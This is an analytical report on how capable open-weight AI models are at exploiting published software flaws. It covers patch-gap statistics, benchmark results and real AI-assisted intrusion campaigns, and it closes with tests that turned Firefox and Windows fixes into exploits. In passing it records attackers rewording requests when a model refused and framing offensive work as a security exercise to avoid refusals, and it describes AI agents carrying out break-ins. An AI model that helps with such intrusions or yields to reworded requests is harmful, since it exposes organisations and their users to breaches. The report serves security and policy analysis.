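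Mandiant's *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first exploited 42% of them, about 25 flaws, after the patch was released. They exploited roughly 16 of those within a month, including two within hours. Attackers also began using much older flaws in 2019, with identifiers from 2010 and 2012.

Mandiant's figures for the 41 n-days of 2023 are similar to those in the 2020 study. CPO Magazine reports that attackers exploited 29% of them within a week and 56% within a month. The 2020 figures work out at about 29% and 64%. The samples are small, but they give little sign that the first month had become more dangerous. Slow cases had become rarer, with only two of the 2023 n-days taking more than six months to be exploited, compared with at least a quarter of exploited flaws in earlier years.

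Well before AI models could build exploits, attackers who wanted an n-day exploit usually had one working within a month. Moody's put the median time to patch an exploited flaw at 87 days, so an attacker who took 30 days would still find most targets unpatched.

Patching has also been getting slower. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) says the average time to patch rose by almost two weeks. According to Passwork, the median organisation had 16 flaws from CISA's catalogue to fix, up from 11 a year earlier, and the share of these flaws that organisations fully fixed fell to 26%. Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records for this part of the study. Verizon's report compared what they showed to "a treadmill picking up speed", according to Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Abbasi adds that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

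Industrial operators patch even more slowly. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about shutting down equipment, which a water company, for example, can't easily do.

In June 2026 CISA ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them postpone less dangerous ones. The deadline for the most urgent flaws can be as short as three days, according to VulnCheck. Inside Privacy reports that CISA's stated reasons included AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them. Taking 87 days to fix a flaw is too slow whether or not attackers have AI, but an organisation that meets a three-day deadline would have fixed its flaws before most of the n-day attacks in Mandiant's studies.

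### What different attackers need

Opportunistic criminals attack whatever they can reach. They need a flaw that exists on many machines and a way to exploit it with little attention to each victim. A third of the flaws in VulnCheck's 2026 count were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of these were in add-ons for WordPress. Sanabria thinks years-old flaws that let an attacker run commands on a victim's machine are keeping these criminals "well fed", so they have no reason to ask a model for new ones. In September, Sanabria had not yet seen the use of zero-days increase.

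Elze (2026), of the security firm TrustedSec, similarly argues in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that a typical ransomware crew needs access, which it can get by buying passwords, tricking an employee or using a known flaw in an exposed device. Elze also recalls that long before AI could write exploits, criminals could cheaply rent exploit kits to attack people's browsers. They needed web traffic and a way to make money, but they didn't need to know how to write an exploit.

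Some ransomware groups have needed more than public exploits. *The 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) identified 39 flaws disclosed in 2025 that ransomware groups had used by the end of the year. Of these, 56% came to light because criminals were already using them as zero-days, up from 33% the year before. A third still had no public exploit in January 2026, so the groups that used them must have had private ones.

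This percentage is the best evidence against the idea that criminals can rely on old flaws, but it covers only flaws disclosed in 2025. A gang that spent the year breaking in through flaws from 2021 would not affect it. Condon and colleagues also note that a few clusters of related flaws can change such a small total a lot. Most of the flaws discussed in the Black Basta gang's internal chats, which were leaked in February 2025, were well-known ways to break in. A small minority were on no list of exploited flaws and had no ready-made exploit.

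What a gang needs depends on how it makes money. Cl0p steals data from many companies at once through zero-days in business software, especially file-transfer programs. Its 2023 attack on one such program, MOVEit, affected more than 2,700 organisations and the data of 95 million people. The method depends on reaching many companies before a patch exists. By contrast, one of the groups behind Akira, the ransomware Mandiant saw most often in 2025, gets in through known flaws in the devices that connect a company's network to the internet.

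Governments have long been able to find or buy zero-days to use against well-defended targets, according to IAPS. In 2025, a Chinese espionage group that Mandiant calls UNC5221 used two zero-days in the same remote-access product within three months. Just over half of the zero-day attacks that Google Cloud could attribute to state espionage groups that year targeted network devices and security appliances. Commercial spyware makers concentrated on phones and browsers, where an attacker may need to chain several exploits.

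But Earth Lamia, another group linked to China, mainly uses flaws that are already public. A government that wants to collect data from many ordinary companies and universities can do so with much the same methods as a criminal. It needs zero-days when the target patches quickly or its spies must stay hidden.

Investigators are also most likely to miss these intrusions. Network devices often keep too few records for anyone to confirm that an attacker exploited them. In Mandiant's cases, the median espionage intrusion lasted 122 days before anyone noticed, compared with nine days for ransomware. Ransomware is easier to count because the criminals want the victim to know, and in 44% of cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The statistics therefore probably make intrusions look simpler than they are, because they leave out spies who use zero-days and are never caught.

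### Whether AI is beside the point

The records support the premise for ordinary crime, because most of these attacks don't require the skills that set Mythos Preview apart. The implication for AI is less clear, since attackers who succeed without it may find a weak model good enough or may have no use for a model at all.

An attacker who can already carry out an attack has a sufficiency threshold of zero by definition, so releasing or restricting a model does not change whether they can do it. The threshold matters for people who cannot yet carry out the attack, and very few of them appear in records of successful intrusions. Those records show that a moderately skilled person can carry out an attack, but not how good a model must be to bring a beginner to the same level. The hacker who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into 14 companies is more useful evidence on that question than all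 the breaches Verizon has recorded.

A shortage of exploits may not be holding attackers back. Condon and colleagues found that by the end of 2025, more than a quarter of the flaws with 2025 identifiers had public exploit code or public details of how to exploit them. Attackers had used only 1% of them. Some of the public code was worthless, and many of the flaws were in software that few people run. Even so, if attackers ignore most of the exploits they can get for free, a model that writes more of them may change little.

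A model could still have helped in particular cases. In December 2025 the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw that became known as React2Shell. Earth Lamia reportedly tried to use it within hours, with exploits its members had found online. VulnCheck found that all the exploits published in the first couple of days were fake. A model that could build a real one from the public fix might have given the group a working attack a day or two sooner, while more targets were still unpatched. Elze expects models like Mythos to make n-days and slow patching more dangerous in this way, but he thinks stolen passwords and exposed devices will remain the main problem for most organisations.

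When a model makes an existing attack much cheaper, the result for the victim can be similar to when it enables someone to carry out a new one. Suppose a skilled intruder values a day's work at $2,000 and needs three days to get through a small company's network. If one victim in 20 pays a $50,000 ransom, the average return is $2,500 for $6,000 of work, so the intruder goes elsewhere. With a model doing most of the work, the intruder might need only half a day, worth $1,000. The attack would then be profitable on average if running the model cost less than $1,500, and the company would become a worthwhile target.

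Sanabria thinks criminals would quickly adopt AI that could carry out a whole attack, though a cost of $10,000 or more might deter them.

In real cases, it can be hard to tell whether AI made an intrusion possible or only increased its scale. In early 2026, according to IAPS, a single attacker reportedly used AI to help break into nine Mexican government organisations, compromising hundreds of servers in less than two months. That is a lot of work for one person, which suggests that AI increased the scale of the attack, but it is unclear whether the same person could have broken into even one of the organisations without it.

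The national totals are even harder to interpret. Exploitation rose from 20% to 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data before the strongest hacking models of 2026 existed, and CPO Magazine reports that Verizon's researchers blamed slow patching more than AI. Mandiant also did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Since exploitation's share of breaches can rise by half in a year for other reasons, another rise of that size would not by itself show that open-weight models had crossed a threshold.

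## Breaking into unpatched internet-facing systems

Breaking into an unpatched machine on the open internet probably takes less capability than any other attack a model might help with. The machine may be a web server, an online shop or a device that lets employees connect to the office from home. Its software has a published flaw, often with published exploit code. Because organisations take months to patch, attackers have plenty of targets. To judge whether models are good enough for such attacks, tests on real flaws and records of individual campaigns are better evidence than national breach totals.

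### The work that remains once a flaw is public

An attacker who has read about a flaw still has to find machines that run the affected version with the affected feature switched on. The public exploit may be fake, broken or written for a different version, so the attacker may have to repair it. If it fails, they have to work out whether the code is wrong or the target is safe. They then repeat this on the next target, perhaps thousands of times.

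A model can exploit a published flaw with ordinary programming skill and many attempts. Finding a new flaw is harder, because the model has to search a large program for a mistake that may not be there. A published description narrows the search to one part of the program and explains what a successful attack should achieve. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that one simple check can confirm success, such as whether the attacker can now run commands on the machine. A failed attempt, however, may give no useful clue about what went wrong.

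Criminals don't need a model when a common hacking tool already includes a reliable exploit. A model matters more when the flaw is public but nobody has published an exploit that works without changes. Most tests measure this harder task by giving the model a description of the flaw and asking it to build the exploit.

### Tests on published flaws

In early 2024, open models could not break into websites on their own. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 broke into 73% of the test websites the researchers had built. The older GPT-3.5 broke into 7%, and the open models tested broke into none.

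Two months later, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 disclosed flaws in real software, most of them in web applications. Each model had the published descriptions of the flaws, a web browser and a command line. With five attempts at each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. GPT-3.5 and eight open models, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, exploited none.

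GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of individual attempts, which cost $3.52 each on average, so a working exploit cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need half an hour, at a cost of $25. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one, so the descriptions must have helped it to exploit flaws as well as to find them.

Fifteen flaws is a small sample, and Fang and colleagues could include only software they could set up and attack themselves. But the difference between 13 and zero is too large to be an accident of the sample. In April 2024, the capability needed to exploit these flaws lay somewhere between that of GPT-4 and that of the best open models in the test.

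*CVE-Bench* (2025) is a larger and more demanding set of 40 published flaws in web applications, all with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Each comes with a working copy of the vulnerable application and a reference exploit that proves the attack is possible. Many of the flaws are in content management systems such as WordPress, which opportunistic criminals favour as targets.

Fan and colleagues tested four open models on an updated version of this benchmark, again giving them a description of each flaw. The table shows each model's average success rate per attempt and the number of flaws it exploited at least once.

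| Model | Success rate per attempt | Flaws exploited in 16 attempts | Flaws exploited with a self-revising harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 26% | 15 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 17% | 11 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17% | 11 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 16% | 12 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

The first two columns of results come from a deliberately minimal harness. The last column comes from a self-revising harness that Fan and colleagues developed. After a failed attempt, it has the model diagnose what went wrong and rewrite the agent's instructions and tools in several ways, then continues with the versions that got furthest. It was limited to 16 attempts per flaw, so the additional successes came from better use of the attempts.

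The average success rates understate how reliably each model exploited the flaws it could handle, because they include flaws it could not. DeepSeek V3.1 never exploited 29 of the 40 flaws with the minimal harness, so to average 17% it must have succeeded in about 60% of its attempts on the other 11. The other three models also succeeded more than half the time on the flaws they could exploit. An opportunistic criminal can choose targets with flaws that the model can exploit, but someone who wants to get into a particular company can use the model this way only if the company has one of those flaws.

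CVE-Bench first came out in March 2025, so the models' training data could have included accounts of its flaws. That might explain why each model exploited between six and eight of the flaws in 16 attempts even without the descriptions. This matters little when an attack uses an old flaw, since the attacker can look up the same information. But the models might do worse on a flaw that became public last week, which their training data would not cover.

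Noah Lebovic's April 2026 test avoids this problem because the flaws in its ten private scenarios were unpublished. The scenarios included a shop, a bank and a camera. Models had to find the flaw in each as well as exploit it, which is more than this threshold requires. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 did best among the open models, and even a small Qwen model completed one full exploit.

DeepSeek released V4-Pro that month. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) found it weaker than GLM 5.1 but good at different scenarios. When Lebovic took the better of the two models' results in each scenario, the pair matched Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.7. A full run cost $3.57 with V4-Pro and $129.24 with Opus 4.7. V4-Pro's predecessor, V3.2, had made no real progress on the same test.

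With only ten scenarios, one extra success would noticeably change a model's score. Counting the pair's better result also gives it two chances where Opus had one, although Lebovic reasonably replies that most users are limited more by money than by the number of attempts. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, completed no exploits, so not all of the new open models were good enough for even the easiest of Lebovic's flaws.

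XBOW found a similar change over the first half of 2026. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers models it tested between January and July, including the strongest in several price ranges. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, told Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that cheaper models "are crossing a certain threshold" at which they become worth using. Half a year earlier, an open model would lose track of a long, complicated task, so giving it more time didn't help. By August it could use the extra time, and it was cheap enough for XBOW to let it run until it sometimes outperformed a frontier model.

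XBOW also found that access to a website's source code helped the models less than being able to interact with the running site. That suits an attacker on the internet, who can send requests to the site but usually can't read its code.

XBOW sells AI security tests, so it benefits if customers believe that AI is good at hacking and that criminals can afford it. Ziegler's threshold is also based on when a model is good value for XBOW, whose staff know how to use it well. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives some support from another company in the same business. Irregular ran the model on its own machines, as a criminal could, and found it strongest on short, well-defined tasks. The model also solved three tasks that required several steps and a change of approach after the first one failed.

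### Attacks on real systems

AI did not get the attacker past this threshold in the first well-documented campaign of 2026. Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker had low-to-medium skill and used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. Cyberwarzone reports that the models were DeepSeek and Claude, and that DeepSeek turned information about the targets into attack plans.

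The attacker got into the firewalls by trying common passwords on devices that required only a password to log in. Attempts to exploit known flaws in other systems mostly failed because the owners had patched the flaws or ran versions that were not affected. AWS found that the attacker could not fix a failed exploit or find another way in. The models let one person or a small group work at the scale of a much larger team, but they did not give a mediocre hacker the skill to exploit published flaws reliably.

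By May an attacker was trying to have an AI agent carry out the whole break-in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker who had connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent framework and sent the resulting agent orders through Telegram. The agent downloaded a public exploit, listed 84 machines running the affected product and found one with a vulnerable version. The exploit failed because it needed a feature that the machine's owner had not enabled.

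The agent then looked for a better target. It compared how widely people used ten product families, searched for recent flaws with public exploits, and chose a workflow tool with more than 25,000 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these and found three vulnerable versions. The tool's exploit needed a form that anyone could fill in without logging in, but the agent could not find one.

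The hacker had more success working by hand, using other published flaws to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 machines. Unit 42's report, which Poireault (2026) dates to 30 July in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, concludes that the agent failed narrowly, since a less careful configuration would have let it in. That is fair, but the agent's judgment was also poor. It identified what the second exploit required only after choosing the product and starting to examine targets. It later exposed the operation by sharing the hacker's home folder on the open internet, which is how Unit 42 got the files.

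The hacker used DeepSeek's own online service rather than running the model privately, and the service evidently did not stop him. He also tried OpenAI's coding tool, but OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign. So far, an attacker who wants to avoid safeguards may not need to download a model if a permissive company will run it for him. Open weights would matter more if such companies became stricter.

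Criminals have taken an interest in open models. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help them. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described these discussions, also said that many of the AI-written exploits then circulating were not very good. The security company KELA (2026) found members of the ransomware group The Gentlemen discussing Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi in leaked chats. They used models to write code and look up technical questions. One member had built a control panel in three days with AI but warned that users still needed to understand and correct the AI's output.

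People who worked with The Gentlemen and another ransomware group, INC, had an AI agent carry out intrusions while a person chose the victim and reviewed every step. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes records of the operation that the security company SOCRadar found on an open server. The operators targeted an estimated 62 organisations and exploited at least three published flaws in remote-access and server-management software. They used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, and reworded their requests when a model refused.

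These records are good evidence that AI can do much of the work in this kind of attack for skilled criminals, but they are less useful for measuring how good the model has to be. SOCRadar thought reused passwords did more than anything else to extend the attacks. At one victim, the same password opened the remote-access system, the servers and the backups.

The largest set of cases involves Cairn, an open-source harness for security testing. A user gives it a target and an objective, and it coordinates several AI agents to look for a way in. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study by the security company NorForge, describes more than 20 Cairn control panels that people had left open to the internet and were probably using for attacks. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups had misused Cairn.

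*ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (Antipov, 2026) reports that AI agents attacked 1,200 websites in four countries and broke into more than 100 companies. If each company had one site, about one in twelve attacks succeeded. The attackers used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the successor to the small model that had failed all of Lebovic's scenarios in April. They also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which can also run other companies' models, so its use does not prove that a Claude model did the difficult parts.

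The number of victims also doesn't show how many attacks used published flaws, since a website can be breached through a weak password or a mistake in its own code. Even so, this is the best evidence that a cheap model from a developer that generally publishes its weights can contribute to successful attacks on many real systems.

In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) described another campaign that used Cairn, apparently also with DeepSeek. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers gained access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets. That success rate of about half is much higher than that of the mass attacks on websites, and the victims included semiconductor and defence organisations.

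Cairn's attacks can also fail. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes Amazon's investigation of attacks on universities in East Asia. In one attack, the agents took 148 actions over 16 hours without success. They tried Log4Shell, a well-known flaw from 2021 that most careful administrators fixed years ago. In another, they spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, which also failed. A model that can exploit published flaws is of little use against a target that has none, even if it keeps trying for hours.

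Other investigations that autumn found attackers using agents to work faster or attack more targets. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used a system of 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked another AI hacking tool, CyberStrikeAI, to an intrusion at an internet provider, where the attacker compromised three servers within 13 minutes. Security staff who take an hour to respond to an alarm would be too late to prevent this, even if a person could have carried out every step without AI.

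### When open-weight models became good enough

Whether open-weight models are capable enough depends on the attacker. For an experienced attacker who can choose among many flaws and targets, they are, and they probably were before Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders in April 2026. DeepSeek V3.1 and the Qwen3 model in Fan and colleagues' tests date from the summer of 2025, and Kimi K2.5 from January 2026. With a minimal harness, which attackers could have built at the time, each could exploit at least 11 critical web flaws. Defenders therefore never had a head start on the easier published flaws.

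That date is based on tests against copies of vulnerable applications, with no security staff watching. It also depends on the attacker being able to pick suitable flaws and notice when the model makes a mistake, as the ransomware operators did by reviewing every step.

Open models took longer to become good enough to run an agent that works through real targets with little supervision. The middle of 2026 is a reasonable estimate. The DeepSeek agent that Unit 42 studied failed in May, but by October attackers using Cairn had broken into more than 100 companies. XBOW also found that cheaper models stopped getting lost on long tasks between February and August, which fits this timing. However, the attackers in October may have used a closed model for some of the work, and they had a better harness as well as a newer model.

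Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to either kind of attacker, since V4-Pro completed a run of Lebovic's harder test for less than $4. But an attacker who must get into one particular network may still fail, because even the best result in Fan and colleagues' tests left 22 of the 40 flaws unexploited.

The evidence is too thin to give a date for beginners. The closest case is the FortiGate attacker, who had some skill and used commercial models but still failed to exploit most published flaws. Newer models would probably do better.

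## Turning a published fix into a working exploit

Exploits for old flaws work only against organisations that have neglected their updates. An attacker who can exploit a flaw within days of the fix being published can also reach careful organisations, because even they need time to receive and install updates. This is harder because, in those first days, the attacker often has no public exploit to copy or description of the flaw, and must work from the fix itself.

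A model is good enough for this attack if it can build a working exploit before the fix reaches users. The threshold therefore depends partly on how quickly users get updates. A model that needs two days would be too slow against a program whose users all get the update overnight, but fast enough against a router whose owner gets it two months later.

### Why a fix reveals the flaw

A security fix typically changes a few lines in one place, so an attacker who reads it learns where the mistake was and often what kind it was. The attacker can also test guesses by comparing the two versions, because an input that crashes the old version but not the new one has almost certainly triggered the flaw. A model can use this test to keep trying on its own until it succeeds.

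Mozilla labels the security fixes in Firefox's public code as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaws, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also restricts access to its internal reports on fixed flaws until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). An attacker therefore has to work out which of the many code changes are security fixes.

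With Windows, the attacker's difficulty is reading the fix, because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The attacker has to compare the compiled program before and after the fix, and compiled code lacks most of the names and structure that make source code readable.

AI agents can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the fix. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose agents found a flaw knowing only "roughly what it was about". The maintainer could have exploited it well before the public patch was available.

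Giving defenders strong models produces many more fixes for attackers to study. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has used Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models since February 2026 and has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

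Antipov adds that Mozilla has seen signs that GLM-5.3 can use some of these fixes to exploit flaws that more powerful models found. A model too weak to find a flaw may still be able to exploit it once the fix is published.

### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows

In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues described how Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had written an exploit for a Firefox flaw, although the exploit worked only in a test environment. In June, Xiao and colleagues tested more systematically whether Anthropic's models could turn fixes into exploits, with the models' safeguards switched off.

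Firefox was chosen partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. It downloads updates in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser. If attackers have enough time to exploit the patch gap in Firefox, they probably have enough time with most other software too.

The test used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages and is the usual entry point for attacks on browsers. For each fix, a model received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The model had no internet access and did not see Mozilla's description of the flaw or the test Mozilla's developers wrote to check the fix.

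Each model had three attempts to write a proof of concept for each flaw, with up to three million tokens per attempt. If the model succeeded, it had three more attempts to turn the proof of concept into an exploit. The exploit had to read a secret from a file that code on a web page should not be able to reach, and it had to fail on the repaired version.

For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take complete control of it. The models received the program before and after the patch, automatic reconstructions of the code, and Microsoft's short public notice, all of which an attacker could have had on the day of the patch. The models worked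 on a running copy of Windows Server.

The table shows how many flaws each model could trigger and how many it could exploit. A dash means Xiao and colleagues give no separate figure.

| Model | Firefox proofs of concept (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows proofs of concept (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | – | – | 13 | 0 |
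| Opus 4.6 | – | 1 | – | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

Opus 4.8 triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited far fewer. The best model stood out for building attacks that got past the software's protections, and no longer for reading a fix and locating the flaw. In several attempts on Windows, Opus 4.8 built most of the necessary parts but could not combine them, so a slightly better model might have succeeded.

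Mythos Preview was also more dependable. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept in all 50 attempts for seven flaws. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. An attacker with a dependable model needs fewer attempts and spends less time checking failures.

The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 at Anthropic's prices, or about $2,000 each. One used a flaw that Microsoft had put in its "Exploitation Unlikely" category. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview could trigger 13 of those. Companies that use the ratings to decide which updates can wait may be leaving exploitable flaws until last.

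Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. This somewhat overstates the model's ability, because it failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in each set and experts had built the systems it worked in.

### Exploit times and patch times

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and had all eight after about 12 hours, counting the fastest successful attempt on each flaw. The median gap between a public fix and its release was 19 days. With that gap, all eight exploits would have been ready more than 18 days before ordinary users could install the fix.

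Windows users start in a better position. Microsoft publishes most fixes once a month and normally releases the update at the same time, so a user who installs it immediately may be protected before anyone builds an exploit. Large organisations usually install updates in stages, and even Microsoft's managed service takes 7 to 11 days to update most devices. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device on that service received the patch.

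An attacker can use these Windows exploits only after getting into the computer some other way. For example, a ransomware gang that has logged in with an employee's stolen password could use one to take control of the whole machine.

When Xiao and colleagues published these results, attackers could not get Mythos Preview. The best open-weight model that month, GLM-5.2, was comparable to Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, and Opus 4.6 had exploited one of the 18 Firefox flaws. Nobody appears to have run GLM-5.2 on the same fixes. If the two models are also comparable at exploiting these flaws, an attacker with an open-weight model could occasionally have built an exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in June.

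Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that to take over the whole browser, the attacker would also have needed to escape the sandbox, the isolated process in which Firefox runs code from web pages. Anthropic's test did not require this step.

### Epoch AI's test on the full browser

Epoch AI's researchers tested whether an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could attack the complete browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1.

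For each version, GLM-5.3 received the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. The researchers told it to look for security fixes that were not yet in that version. According to KIberblick, it then worked without further help, deciding which code changes were security fixes, which flaws to use and how to combine them.

The goal was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The visitor only had to load the page. A criminal could use such an attack to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites, and then impersonate the victim.

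Ament and colleagues describe one attempt in which GLM-5.3 found a forthcoming fix for a memory flaw and used the flaw to gain some control inside the browser. Firefox's other protections still kept it from the file. The model diagnosed its crashes, dropped approaches that did not work and added more stages until the whole attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 had failed at this kind of long, connected work on Windows.

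GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Mozilla released the six versions over 40 days, roughly one a week. An attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had about five days to use the exploit before the next version came out, and longer against people who were slow to restart their browsers.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, at the prices charged by companies that run the model. If the data stolen from each victim were worth $10, a criminal would need only 100 victims among the browser's 200 million users to cover that cost.

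But Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. A criminal would not need all of this work. The researchers had to keep the environment offline and limited to old information so that the model could not learn about later fixes, whereas an attacker who targets today's version can use the internet. Even so, a criminal would have to work out how to set up the model and might spend a lot on failed attempts first.

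If an attacker did have to spend $100,000 on preparation and then exploited every weekly release for a year, the preparation would add about $1,900 to the cost of each exploit. A ransomware gang with a large income could afford that. A beginner who wants to try one attack would have to pay the full $100,000, which is too much unless somebody else shares a finished harness.

The model's safeguards did not add to the cost. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, as a criminal also could, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked it.

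### Why the two studies are hard to compare

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions, while Mythos Preview exploited eight of 18 Firefox flaws. The two studies set different tasks, so these results don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model.

| | Anthropic's Firefox test | Epoch AI's Firefox test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The JavaScript engine on its own | The complete browser |
| Starting point | One security fix, supplied by the researchers | All public changes, among which the model had to find the security fixes |
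| Choice of flaw | None | Any flaw the model could use |
| Limit | Three million tokens per attempt | 48 hours per version |
| Other flaws used | None | An unpublished flaw, at least for the most recent versions |

Epoch AI's task was harder because GLM-5.3 had to pick out the useful fixes and get through more layers of protection, but easier in that the model could choose which fix to exploit.

That freedom is worth a lot. Suppose that a model can exploit a share f of the fixes it sees, and that n suitable fixes are public but have not reached users. If success on one fix is independent of success on another, the chance of exploiting at least one is

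1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Opus 4.6 turned one of 18 fixes into a working exploit. Given 20 similar fixes, a model with the same success rate would have a 68% chance of exploiting at least one. At Opus 4.8's rate of two in 18, the chance would be 91%. These figures are only a rough guide, because fixes vary in difficulty and a flaw in the engine gives an attacker only the first stage of an attack on the browser. But they suggest that a model that fails on most fixes can still be good enough for an attacker who has many to try.

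Firefox releases give attackers many fixes to study. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that this version fixed flaws in both the sandbox and memory handling, so an attacker might find clues to several stages of an attack in one release. The next version, Firefox 159, included 167 security patches, according to Arghire's *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer point out that recent totals look high partly because Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found itself and now lists each one separately. Many of the flaws may also be useless to an attacker.

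A more important difference is that, according to Ament and colleagues, all attacks on the most recent Firefox versions combined a flaw from a public fix with a separate, unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 rediscovered the unpublished flaw on its own in every attempt. The model needed it to turn limited control of the browser into access to the visitor's files.

These attacks were therefore part n-day and part zero-day. They show that an open-weight model could use the patch gap to compromise a current browser, but not that public fixes alone were enough. That makes the result more worrying in one respect, because GLM-5.3 could find a new flaw as well as exploit a repaired one. The result is also less certain to last, because Epoch AI reported the new flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Anyone repeating the attack now needs a replacement for that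 flaw.

### Later versions, other software and newer models

Epoch AI's researchers do not know whether similar attacks would work on Firefox 159.0, but KIberblick reports that they think the fix makes such attacks "at least substantially more difficult". Mozilla has since published *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 160.0.1* (2026), which covers a still later version, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on any version after 158.0.1. A repeat would show whether GLM-5.3 depended on one lucky flaw or could regularly find another.

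The same approach failed on Google's Chrome browser after Epoch AI had spent about $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a more capable open-weight model might succeed. They are right to be cautious, given how much preparation the Firefox attacks took. Still, an attacker with the same model and a similar budget could easily have failed too, so for now the result is evidence that GLM-5.3 was not good enough to exploit Chrome's patch gap reliably.

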